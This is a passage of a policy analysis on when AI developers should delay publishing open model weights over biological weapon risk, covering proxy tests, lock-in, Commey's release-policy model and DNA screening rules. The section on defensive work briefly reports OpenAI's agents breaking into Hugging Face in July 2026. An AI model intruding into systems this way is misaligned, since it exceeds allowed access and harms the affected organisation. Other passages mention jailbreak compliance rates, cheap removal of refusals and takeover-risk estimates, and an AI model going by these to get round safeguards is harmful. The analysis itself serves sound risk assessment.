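The base example can show how good a proxy has to be before it is worth waiting for. As before, the model has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, a year's delay leaves nine good years, and publishing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000. Suppose that at the end of the year a proxy test flags 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and that the developer publishes only if the model passes.

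- The model is safe and passes: 0.9 × 0.8 × 90 = 64.8
- The model is dangerous and passes: 0.1 × 0.3 × (90 − 1,000) = −27.3
- The test flags the model and the developer withholds it: 0

Waiting for this test is worth 37.5, less than half the value of waiting for a perfect one. The table gives the results for weaker tests.

| Dangerous models flagged | Safe models wrongly flagged | Probability of danger after a pass | Value of waiting |
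|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 81 |
| 70% | 20% | 4% | 37.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 7.7% | 10.2 |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 0 |

The last test flags dangerous and safe models equally often, so its result is uninformative. A developer would lose a year, ignore the result and choose not to publish. A slightly better test can be just as useless. If a test wrongly flags 20% of safe models, it has to flag about 29% of dangerous ones before a pass lowers the probability of danger below 9%.

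These figures are a partial answer to Krueger's objection that tests can show danger but not safety. Suppose a test never flags a safe model but finds only 40% of the dangerous ones. A pass doesn't prove that a model is safe, since most dangerous models also pass, but it lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 6%, and waiting for the test is worth 26.4. The objection therefore holds for a developer who requires proof of safety before publishing, but not for one who requires only a low enough probability of danger.

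A faster test is also worth more, because a four-week delay loses less than one unit of benefit. The 40% test with 20% false alarms is worth 17.4 if it takes four weeks and 10.2 if it takes a year. For the 70% test, the values are 44.4 and 37.5. A quick adversarial study like OpenAI's can therefore be worth doing even if it misses most dangerous models, but a year-long trial has to be considerably better to justify the wait.

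A developer that thinks danger is less likely needs a better test to justify waiting. If the probability of danger is 0.05, publishing now is worth 50. Waiting a year is worth about 54.8 with the 70% test but only 41.1 with the 40% test, so a developer with only the weaker test should publish now. With an imperfect test, smaller losses from delay are also enough to make publishing now the better choice. At the original probability of 0.1, the expected lasting losses from a year's wait would have to exceed 37.5 with the better test or 10.2 with the weaker one, compared with 81 for a perfect test.

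Nobody knows which row of the table describes any real test. To find out how many dangerous models a test catches, evaluators would need a set of models already known to be dangerous, and the only certain way to identify those is the experiment that nobody may carry out. They can, however, check one proxy against another. When Active Site checked benchmarks against laboratory work, models that had outscored experts on the benchmarks gave novices no significant advantage in completing the core tasks. This suggests that benchmarks raise many false alarms about novices, but it doesn't show how often they miss a real danger.

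### Amodei's tests and Guerra's snapshots

Amodei's call for mandatory tests and Guerra's doubts about end-to-end testing conflict less than they seem to, because the two have shown different things.

A partial test can change a decision. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic, Amodei's company, put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards partly because its own trials found that Claude models gave novices notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring a bioweapon. But Anthropic could revise that decision later because the model was hosted, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Amodei has not shown that such tests would catch most dangerous models. His fear of AI-assisted pandemics is a forecast, and Transformer describes warnings of this kind as resting on limited evidence.

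Guerra argues that each partial test covers a small part of a long path, and that evaluators have to infer the rest. She can hardly think such tests are useless, since her own findings about the capability and weak safeguards of open models also came from partial tests. She has shown that nobody can check the inference from end to end, but not that it fails.

They would probably agree about a model that failed a good test, but a model that passes is a harder case. Amodei's proposal needs a standard for when a developer may publish, and a model that passes today's proxy tests would still carry a risk that no one can state with confidence. The developer of a hosted model can accept that risk for a few months and tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. For published weights, the standard has to be strict enough to allow for everything the test left out, including the help that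 better tools will later give the model's users.

Better tests are feasible. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. According to METR's post, most of that was fixed cost, and skilled staff are harder to find than money. Britain has since founded an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A small share of that would pay for a trial with 353 people in each group. A developer has reason to wait for such a trial only if the trial is already scheduled, it will use a model comparable to the developer's own, and the developer has decided in advance which results would lead it to publish its weights.

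## Counting the lasting costs of withholding weights

In the base example, the lasting losses from withholding a model have so far been a single invented number. The real losses depend on what people do while they wait and whether they come back afterwards.

### How an early lead can become permanent

In economics, path dependence is the tendency of early choices to shape later ones. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that a market can get stuck with one technology if technologies improve as people adopt them. Open models plausibly improve this way. Users write tools for a model, learn its quirks and publish derivatives (retrained or adapted versions), which makes the model more attractive to the next user.

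*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier working paper by Arthur (1983), describes the mechanism in detail. In its model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. For each user, a technology is worth a fixed amount plus a bonus for each user who has already adopted it. Users choose whichever technology is worth more when they arrive and keep it permanently.

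Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 6 before anyone has adopted either, that people who prefer B have the opposite values, and that each adopter adds 0.1. If *a* people have adopted A and *b* have adopted B, someone who prefers B will nevertheless choose A when

6 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*

which happens once A is more than 40 adopters ahead. From then on everybody chooses A, so its lead only grows. On average one side gets this far ahead after about 1,700 arrivals, and each is equally likely to win. But if A's developer delays and B starts with a lead of 20, B's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 74%.

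The worse technology may win. B might have improved faster than A if it had as many users, but it never attracts them. Arthur also found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily reverse the outcome, because a small payment cannot make up for a large lead.

Applying this to open models depends largely on assuming that users never switch. Switching is expensive for a railway, which gains from using the same track gauge as its neighbours (an example from *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net). Switching between language models is often much cheaper. *Open Weight Durability*, a blog post by a supporter of open weights, points out that most of these models are basically the same and that users can swap them into the same software. A company that has retrained a model on its own data has more work to redo, but it can reuse the data.

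### When lock-in does harm

Even a permanent lead may do no harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis use the victory of VHS over Betamax, a rival home video format, to distinguish three situations that people often confuse. If the two formats were equally good, the outcome depended on chance but did not harm buyers. If Betamax later proved better in ways nobody could have known at the time, buyers might regret their choice, but they had not made an avoidable mistake. The market failed only if people knew, or could have known, that Betamax was better, and adopting it was feasible and worth the cost.

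Liebowitz and Margolis call this last situation third-degree path dependence and argue that it is very hard to find. They dispute even the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, which many people believe beat a far better layout. In a later review (Margolis and Liebowitz 1998), they conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior products lack empirical support in private markets.

Their distinction, when applied to open weights, separates a developer's losses from its users' losses. Suppose an American company withholds a model for a year and its would-be users build on Alibaba's Qwen instead. If Qwen serves them equally well, the company has lost customers but the users have lost nothing. If the American model would have been somewhat better, the users have lost the difference in value between the two models, which may be far less than the full value of having a model.

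The economists' test is too strict in one respect, however. Economists use it to judge whether markets make avoidable errors, but a developer considering a delay should count all the expected losses from that delay, including those that nobody could have avoided.

### Downloads, derivatives and the rise of Qwen

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the downloads and derivatives of about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Since late 2023, the lead among open model families has passed from France's Mistral to Meta's Llama and then to Qwen.

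| Model family | Earlier share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% (December 2023) | At most 4% |
| Llama | 44% (August 2024) | 11% |
| Qwen | 1% (January 2024) | 69% |

Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Researchers have also shifted toward Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among scientific papers that used only one family of models, Qwen accounted for 49.9% of the open-weight choices and Chinese models as a whole for 60.5%.

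The measures agree on the direction, but the exact numbers are less certain. Fortune (2026) reported 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, while CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes the same 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. Automated software tests also download small models repeatedly, and a company that downloads a model once may use it for years.

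Someone who fears lock-in can point to the speed of this shift. Developers who wanted a good open model built on Qwen instead of waiting for Meta to improve Llama. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, so the growth did not come only from launches. Even American companies now build on Chinese models. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters in those months were retrained, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

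The same figures are awkward for this argument, because Mistral and Llama had early leads too. In August 2024, when Llama had 44% of new derivatives, Arthur's model might have suggested that it would keep growing. Eighteen months later it had 11%. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Meta's share of the text processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. (Lambert and Brand had data only on the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was among them.)

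Mistral and Meta were still publishing models when they lost their leads to improving rivals, so withholding was not the cause. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes the adoption of Chinese models mainly to their being the most capable available. Hugging Face (2026) finds that organisations that stop improving their models tend to lose share quickly.

Late arrivals can also do well. After 180 days, the larger version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, had about 20 times as many downloads as Lambert and Brand's benchmark, roughly the tenth most-downloaded model of its size at the same age. By spring 2026, OpenAI's handful of open models had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's published models combined. If OpenAI lost users by postponing the launch a few weeks, the loss is too small to see in these figures.

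OpenAI's fame probably helped it recover, and a small laboratory might find that harder. Scientists have also been slower to adopt gpt-oss, which appears in 0.7% of the single-family papers, against 22.0% for Qwen, although some of that gap must reflect the time it takes to write and publish a paper. Neither Mistral nor Meta has regained its lead, so the data show that positions are easily lost and that newcomers can gain ground, but not that a former leader can return. Qwen's lead is larger than theirs were, but it is unknown whether it would survive a clearly better open model from another developer.

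The evidence suggests that adoption follows quality more than an early lead, at least over a year or two. A developer could expect to win back many users after a delay if its model were still among the best, but that may be hard to achieve. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open models only 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. If the gap is similar on other tasks, a frontier developer that waited a year would publish a model that was already behind its open competitors.

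The developer could limit this loss by continuing to publish smaller models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and people who build on a small model may later move to a larger one from the same family. This helps only if the smaller models are less dangerous than the withheld one.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants American laboratories to publish more weights, argues that the move to Chinese models harms users too. It cites government tests from 2025 in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. It also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that a DeepSeek model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned topics such as Tibet.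 If these findings hold for current models, users who switch lose some security as well as a little quality. The difference in refusals matters less for biological weapons, because a determined attacker can cheaply remove refusals from American open weights as well.

### Rules that outlive their reasons

A developer can end a voluntary delay by publishing, but a legal restriction can last long after people have stopped believing in the reason for it. Companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to pay too, and companies that benefit from the rule will lobby to keep it. An official who repeals it may be blamed for the next attack, but few people will blame one who leaves it in place.

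How often this happens is uncertain. Margolis and Liebowitz found little evidence of harmful lock-in in markets but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". In their earlier article, they accepted that changing an institution can cost so much that people keep it even after experience has revealed a better one. A company can profit by replacing a rival's bad product, but laws face no equivalent competition.

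American restrictions on AI are too recent to show what happens to them after their original purpose is gone. The export-control order on Anthropic's models dates only from June 2026.

If a law against releasing weights outlasts the reasons for it, developers cannot repair the resulting loss by releasing the weights, because the law forbids it. The law ends only if legislators repeal it or gave it an expiry date at the start. The persistence of rules is therefore a strong objection to a statutory ban but a weak one to a developer's own decision to wait.

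The risk of a ban could even be a reason to delay release, because a delay that prevented an attack would also prevent a ban passed in response. Scott Alexander predicts on Astral Codex Ten that the first few deaths would bring a ban. If he is right, that law would probably be broader than one legislators had time to consider.

### Concentration in a few firms

If capable models are available only as services, their owners can raise prices, refuse customers or change the model without notice. Customers who have built their business around the service have little bargaining power, and a fault in one model affects all of them at once. The industry letter that Microsoft coordinated in July 2026 adds that customers who leave a provider can lose the knowledge they have built up with it. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, worries that people without them may end up as "corporate serfs".

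Open models appear to put pressure on closed ones. Any company with enough chips can host a published model, and the Manhattan Institute argues that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but competitive pressure from successful open models led the Chinese company to begin publishing its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

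The evidence that open weights prevent concentration is weaker. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports that Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of the text processed through OpenRouter in early December 2026. It also cites a Lowy Institute analysis in which American models had more than 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025, and 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. Open weights had changed developers' choices much more than the general public's. The open-weight market is also concentrated, since most new derivatives are based on Qwen. But these developers depend less on Alibaba than they would on the provider of a closed model, because Alibaba cannot withdraw a model they have downloaded.

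One developer's delay has little effect on market concentration when others are publishing good models. If all the leading developers withheld their weights for several years, smaller companies might close and specialists might move to the firms with the best models. A later release would bring prices down again but would not restore those companies. Commercial incentives could produce the same result even if no one were worried about biological risk. *Open Weight Durability* suggests that laboratories publish weights largely because they are behind, and that a Chinese company whose models overtook Claude and GPT would probably stop.

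### Safety and defensive work not done

Researchers outside the large companies need weights for some kinds of safety work. With them, they can examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it, or study it with its refusals removed, and few hosted services allow all three. Open models are already common in research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* reports that they made up 59.3% of the model families used in papers that compared several families, though many of those papers may have included an open model only for comparison.

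Defenders sometimes need weights immediately, and a release a year later would be too late to help. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The Manhattan Institute reports that Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers.

Open weights prevented a lasting loss here, but the example concerns a computer attack. One open model was enough, so Hugging Face would have lost nothing if another developer had withheld a similar one. A closed provider could also have helped by giving a known defender a version with fewer restrictions. The case for open weights in biology would need examples of work on vaccines, detection or treatment that researchers could not do with existing open models or through supervised access.

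Releasing the weights later makes up for withholding them in some research, but not all. A study of how models represent biological knowledge can usually start a year late and reach the same result. The delay matters if the findings were needed to make a more dangerous model safe before its release, or if an outbreak happened before the study was done.

### Weighing 100,000 deaths against a larger risk

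The forum post that estimated perhaps 100,000 expected deaths a year from sufficiently capable open models gives lost safety research as the decisive reason not to withhold them. Its author expects most deaths from AI to come later, from systems that can do all human intellectual work and might escape human control. Open models could reduce that danger by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

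The estimate of deaths starts from COVID-19, which the author says killed around 30 million people. The author thinks open models that can help amateurs make biological weapons would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or an average pandemic that kills 100 million. The author allows for much worse outbreaks and for the possibility that one well-publicised attack would inspire others, and a reader of the post thought 0.1 points was too low. But using the 7 million confirmed COVID-19 deaths instead of 30 million would give only 7,000 a year. The estimate is therefore a rough judgement that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

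At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that publishing the weights, rather than offering the model only as a service, has ordinary benefits that large, and would oppose release on those grounds alone.

Counting the later risk of an AI takeover reverses the conclusion. The author puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Open models that caused 100,000 deaths a year for five years would offset those deaths if they reduced the larger expected toll by one part in 3,200.

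This makes the argument look stronger than it is. Nobody can measure a change in takeover risk as small as one part in 3,200, or be sure that the change would be a reduction. The author accepts that open weights would also help outsiders make AI more capable, and considers this probably harmful. If that harm slightly outweighed the benefit to safety research, publishing the weights would cause deaths now and later.

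The conclusion also depends on how large someone thinks the later risk is. For the trade to be worth making, a person who expected AI to kill 0.01% of humanity, or 800,000 people, would need open models to prevent more than 60% of those deaths. The author says the trade would probably not be worth making if governments and companies would reliably handle future risks well, and that its benefits would fall substantially if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

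A commenter raised a more practical objection. They had looked for safety research using the weights of DeepSeek's two largest models and found little. Researchers mostly used models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could publish small models and withhold the largest without losing much safety research, until the small ones also became dangerous. Fewer customers would also mind if developers removed virology from a small model's training data.

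The post compares a world where such open models exist with one where none do, but it does not estimate the effect of one developer waiting. If nobody else published a similar model in the meantime, a year's delay by the first developer to reach this level might prevent about 100,000 expected deaths but hold up a year's research. If a rival had already published one, the delay would prevent few deaths and hold up little research.

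### When waiting shrinks the later benefits

The base example can show how large the lasting losses from waiting must be to outweigh the value of a test. Waiting a year already loses the model's first 10 units of benefit. Suppose it also removes a share *s* of the 90 units that would follow, because some users never come back. Everything else stays the same, including the 0.1 probability of danger and the loss of 1,000 from publishing a dangerous model.

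The better proxy test flags 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A model therefore has a 0.75 probability of passing, made up of 0.72 for a safe model and 0.03 for a dangerous one. The developer publishes after a pass, so the value of waiting is:

0.75 × 90 × (1 − *s*) − 0.03 × 1,000 = 67.5 × (1 − *s*) − 30

Publishing now is worth 0, and waiting is better when *s* is below about 56%. With the test that flags only 40% of dangerous models, the value of waiting becomes 70.2 × (1 − *s*) − 60, so waiting is better only when *s* is below about 15%.

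| Test, after a year's wait | Largest *s* if the probability of danger is 0.1 | Largest *s* if it is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 42% |
| Flags 70% of dangerous models | 56% | 7% |
| Flags 40% of dangerous models | 15% | None: publish now |

So a developer can accept large lasting losses only if it has both a good test and a serious suspicion. A faster test would make larger losses acceptable. If the 40% test took four weeks instead of a year, waiting would be worthwhile until *s* reached about 22%, and the shorter delay would presumably drive away fewer users.

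No study has measured *s*. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so the base example's even spread of benefits over ten years is probably too generous. If half of the 100 units instead come in the first year, before better models replace this one, a year's delay leaves 50 units rather than 90, equivalent to an *s* of 44%. The 40% test would then not be worth waiting for. The 70% test still would be, but its value would fall from 37.5 to 7.5.

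But a model that becomes obsolete may also become less dangerous to publish, since attackers can use the better models too. If substitutes reduce the benefits and the possible harm by the same share, *s*, waiting for the 70% test is worth 37.5 × (1 − *s*), which is less than before but never negative. The thresholds in the table therefore apply only to losses that reduce the benefits but leave the danger unchanged. Losing users is one such loss, because a hospital that has settled on Qwen may ignore the new model while an attacker still downloads it.

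### One delay or a standing restriction

People who favour a short delay can reply that most of these costs come from a different policy. The worst outcomes require many developers to withhold their best models for years, or a government to make them do so. A company that postpones one model for two months to run a test does not create a law, drive its competitors out of business or stop researchers from using the hundreds of existing open models, and its users may not notice the delay.

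The distinction holds as long as the delay is an exception. Suppose a developer produces a new model every year and waits a year before publishing each one, so that it always offers last year's model. If open competitors are about six months behind the frontier, its models will already be out of date when released, and other developers will have little reason to build on them. Each delay looks modest on its own, but if every model is delayed, the developer loses its place among open models almost as surely as it would under a ban.

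This matters for the tiebreaker because a developer that waits when nobody knows how much uplift its model gives will probably face the same question with its next model, and may have only a weaker test to answer it if benchmarks have become too easy. So it should compare the test with the lasting cost of delaying every model the same reasoning applies to. An *s* of 5% for one postponement might become 30% for a company whose users have learned to expect delays, which is too much for the 40% test but still acceptable for the 70% test.

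## Choosing between release, a time-limited delay and continued control

So far, the developer in the base example has had three options: publish the weights now, publish them later or never publish them. It could also give the model to defenders first, publish a version that lacks the dangerous knowledge, or keep offering the model only as a service. The best choice depends on who goes without the model while the weights are withheld, and on whether anyone uses that time to prepare.

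### A model of four release policies

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a 2026 preprint by Daniel Commey, compares four policies:

- Controlled access: the developer keeps the weights and offers the model as a service.
- A defender-first window: selected defenders get the model for a limited period, and then the developer publishes it.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes immediately, with refusals and other default safeguards in place.
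- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes immediately, with few safeguards.

These policies affect three groups differently. If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy, a model trained on its answers or a foreign model. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but in Commey's baseline they take 1.43 years on average, compared with 1.05 for adversaries, so withholding the weights delays defenders about four and a half months longer. Opportunistic attackers, who act only when access is easy, have few other routes, so publication gives them nearly the whole capability.

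Commey ranks the policies by their total welfare, *W*. For a policy *r*, this is:

*W*(*r*) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−*ρt*) [*b*ᵣ(*t*) − *H*ᵣ(*t*)] d*t* − *I*ᵣ

Here *b*ᵣ(*t*) is the yearly benefit at time *t*, *H*ᵣ(*t*) is the expected yearly harm, and *ρ* is the discount rate, which makes later years count for less. The integral adds up benefit minus harm over all future years. Commey sets *ρ* at 0.35, so a benefit counts for 70% of its value if it comes after one year and 3% if it comes after ten.

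The last term, *I*ᵣ, is a one-time loss that occurs because nobody can recall the weights. Ordinary misuse belongs in *H*ᵣ, and *I*ᵣ covers only what the yearly terms leave out, which avoids counting permanence twice. In the baseline, *I*ᵣ is 0.38 for safeguarded weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted ones and 0 for controlled access. Controlled access can also cause permanent losses, for example if someone breaks into the developer's systems or a government takes control of the service, so Commey also tries values of up to 0.65 for controlled access in the main set of calculations.

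### If a state already has a substitute

Suppose a hostile state already has an equally useful model. Withholding the weights then takes nothing away from the state, though it may still stop less capable attackers, and it may leave defenders without a useful tool. Compared with controlled access, publishing safeguarded weights adds Δ*b* to yearly benefits and Δ*m* to yearly harm from opportunistic misuse, while defenders who use the model reduce yearly harm by Δ*h*. A constant gain of *g* a year is worth *g* ÷ *ρ* in total, so publishing has the higher welfare when

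(Δ*b* + Δ*h* − Δ*m*) ÷ 0.35 > 0.38

Multiplying both sides by 0.35 shows that the net yearly gain has to exceed 0.133.

Commey's other baseline inputs show roughly how demanding this is. Publishing raises yearly benefits from 0.08 to 0.34, a gain of 0.26. Opportunistic misuse of minimally restricted weights would do 0.62 of harm a year, but the default safeguards deter 62% of it, leaving 0.236. Controlled access still allows 0.025, so publishing adds 0.211. The net gain is therefore 0.049, but defenders would still have to prevent another 0.084 of harm a year to make publishing the better choice. If the safeguards deterred only 30% of misuse, defenders would have to prevent 0.282. The 30% figure may be more realistic for biology, since anyone can download a version of a popular model with its refusals already removed.

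The condition is also less informative about biology than about conflicts between states. A state with its own weapons programme gains little from one more open model. Novices and small groups have no programme and often no substitute for the model, and most biological evaluations are designed to measure their uplift. They come under Δ*m*, and just one of them might start a pandemic.

The result also depends on the high discount rate. Suppose the permanent loss of 0.38 represents a pandemic ten years after release. With a discount rate of 0.05 instead of 0.35, that loss would be about 20 times as large, or 7.6. The net yearly gain would then have to exceed 0.05 × 7.6 = 0.38, nearly three times the original threshold.

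### How far the results depend on the inputs

Commey calculated the best policy for the baseline and for 2,048 other combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of the 2,048 cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

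The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year limit. In 6.9% of cases, the best two policies are within 0.01 of each other, while the typical gap is 0.227. Most of these near ties involve the defender-first window.

The percentages count combinations that Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities, and they change a lot with the ranges. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases when the ranges are narrower and in 32.3% when they are wider, just behind safeguarded weights at 33.4%. Within the main set, it is best in 2.5% of the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of the quarter with the most. The size of the benefits matters about as much. Controlled access is best in 31.5% of cases when the benefits of wider access are in the lowest quarter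 of their range, and in 6.5% when they are in the highest.

None of the model's inputs is a measurement, and Commey's evidence comes mostly from cybersecurity. The ranges also look too mild for a pandemic. At the baseline, safeguarded release adds 0.26 of benefit a year, worth 0.74 in total. The largest permanent loss from safeguarded release in the main set is 0.65, so it could cancel those benefits only if ordinary misuse added further losses. In the base example, the expected loss from publishing equals the entire benefit. For pandemic risk, the model is therefore useful as a list of things to estimate, but not as a ranking of policies.

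### Whether defenders can finish in time

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* a year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of *λ*, and the window lasts *τ* years. In Commey's model, the probability of success is

*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

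The first part is the chance that defenders finish before the adversaries with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. Defenders take about five months on average at a rate of 2.5 per year, and two years at a rate of 0.5.

| Defenders' rate | One-year window, adversary rate 0.95 | Unlimited window, adversary rate 0.95 | One-year window, adversary rate 2 |
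|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The last column shows what happens if adversaries find a substitute after six months on average, which is roughly how far the best open models trail closed ones on some tasks.

A longer window barely helps slow defenders if adversaries are fast. Even if the developer never released the weights, defenders with a rate of 0.5 would finish first only 34% of the time. A long window is much more useful when substitutes are slow to appear. If adversaries took five years on average to obtain one, the same defenders would succeed 36% of the time with a one-year window and 63% with a three-year window.

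The formula leaves out leaks. If a developer sends the weights to 50 organisations and each has a 1% chance of leaking them within a year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will. The developer could avoid most of this risk by instead giving biologists a hosted version with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers face, where that is enough for their work.

Some biological defences can be updated within a short delay. In October 2025, a study in *Science* showed that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. They could do this quickly because the defence was software maintained by a few companies. The software will need repeated updates, since a screener that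 passes a test this year may miss next year's designs.

Other defences need factories, trained staff or laws, and a model can do little to speed those up. Even screening spreads slowly. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, wants more than 80% of the companies that supply synthetic DNA or the machines for making it to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Meeting that goal would still leave up to a fifth of them without such screening. Official guidance can also be late. An American screening standard was due to change on 13 October 2026, so that suppliers would check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

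Most of these defences do not depend on the withheld model. Suppliers, for example, can improve their screening without access to it. A developer that wants such a defence in place before publishing the model can wait without giving anyone early access.

### Waiting for defences without learning anything

In the base example, a developer that waits a year, learns nothing and publishes anyway ends up with −10, which is 90 units of benefit minus an expected loss of 100. Suppose that, during the year, new defences reduce the harm a dangerous model would do by a share *d*. The result is then

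90 − 100 × (1 − *d*) = 100*d* − 10

This is positive when *d* is more than 10%. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing new about the model during the year. The objection that nobody can test the risk safely doesn't affect this reason for delay.

But the 10% threshold assumes that the defences would come too late to help if the developer published now. Many defences would also protect people from a model that was already public, which makes immediate release less dangerous too. Let *e* be the share of the harm from an immediate release that the defences would come too late to prevent. The expected loss from publishing now is then 100 × [*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*)], and publishing now is worth 100*d*(1 − *e*). Waiting is better only if

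*d* × *e* > 10%

If the defences would come too late for all of the harm, *e* is 1 and a 10% reduction is enough. In the earlier example of 20 attackers a year, the danger stays constant for five years. One year's harm is a fifth of the total, so the defences would have to reduce the harm by more than half. If the danger were spread evenly over ten years, no defence could justify the wait.

To estimate *e*, the developer has to consider when attackers would get past the step that the defence blocks, which may be long before they attack. *e* is higher if attackers can buy DNA before suppliers start screening for it, since they can keep it for years, and lower if they need two years of practice before ordering anything.

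A developer can also run a test during the same year. In the table, *e* is set to 1 and the test is the better of the two proxies from the earlier example, which flags 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones.

| Reduction in harm from new defences | Wait without a test | Wait for the 70% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 (never publish) | 37.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 40.5 |
| 25% | 15 | 45 |
| 50% | 40 | 52.5 |

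Defences add less value when a developer has a good test, because the test already keeps most dangerous models from being published. They matter most to a developer with no useful test, and such a developer also has the weakest other reasons to wait.

Path dependence raises the threshold. If a one-year delay permanently eliminates 5% of the later benefits, the first calculation becomes 85.5 − 100 × (1 − *d*), and the defences must reduce the harm by more than 14.5%.

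### The American rules on synthetic DNA

A developer that finished a model in November 2026 had reason to consider delaying its release until a new defence was in place. On 5 November, the White House issued a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The rules take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation.

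Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with screening software tested by a government laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

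Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the policy's move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an account of reporting by *Science*. But attackers are unlikely to be federally funded, and privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from suppliers that do not screen customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover machines already in use or other ways of altering DNA. NIST also has to do a lot of work quickly without assured funding.

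The policy could lead to screening that it doesn't require. Suppliers that serve both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American requirements to keep access to the American market. Neither effect is certain, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to take on the cost of screening.

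Whether to wait for the policy depends on how much *new* screening it causes, since some suppliers would screen without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of potential attackers would have to order synthetic DNA, that 30% of those would otherwise have used a supplier that starts screening because of the policy, and that the screening stops 60% of them. The policy would then reduce the harm by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 9%. Waiting out the 340-day phase-in would lose about 9.3 units of benefit, slightly more than the developer would gain by waiting even if *e* were 1.

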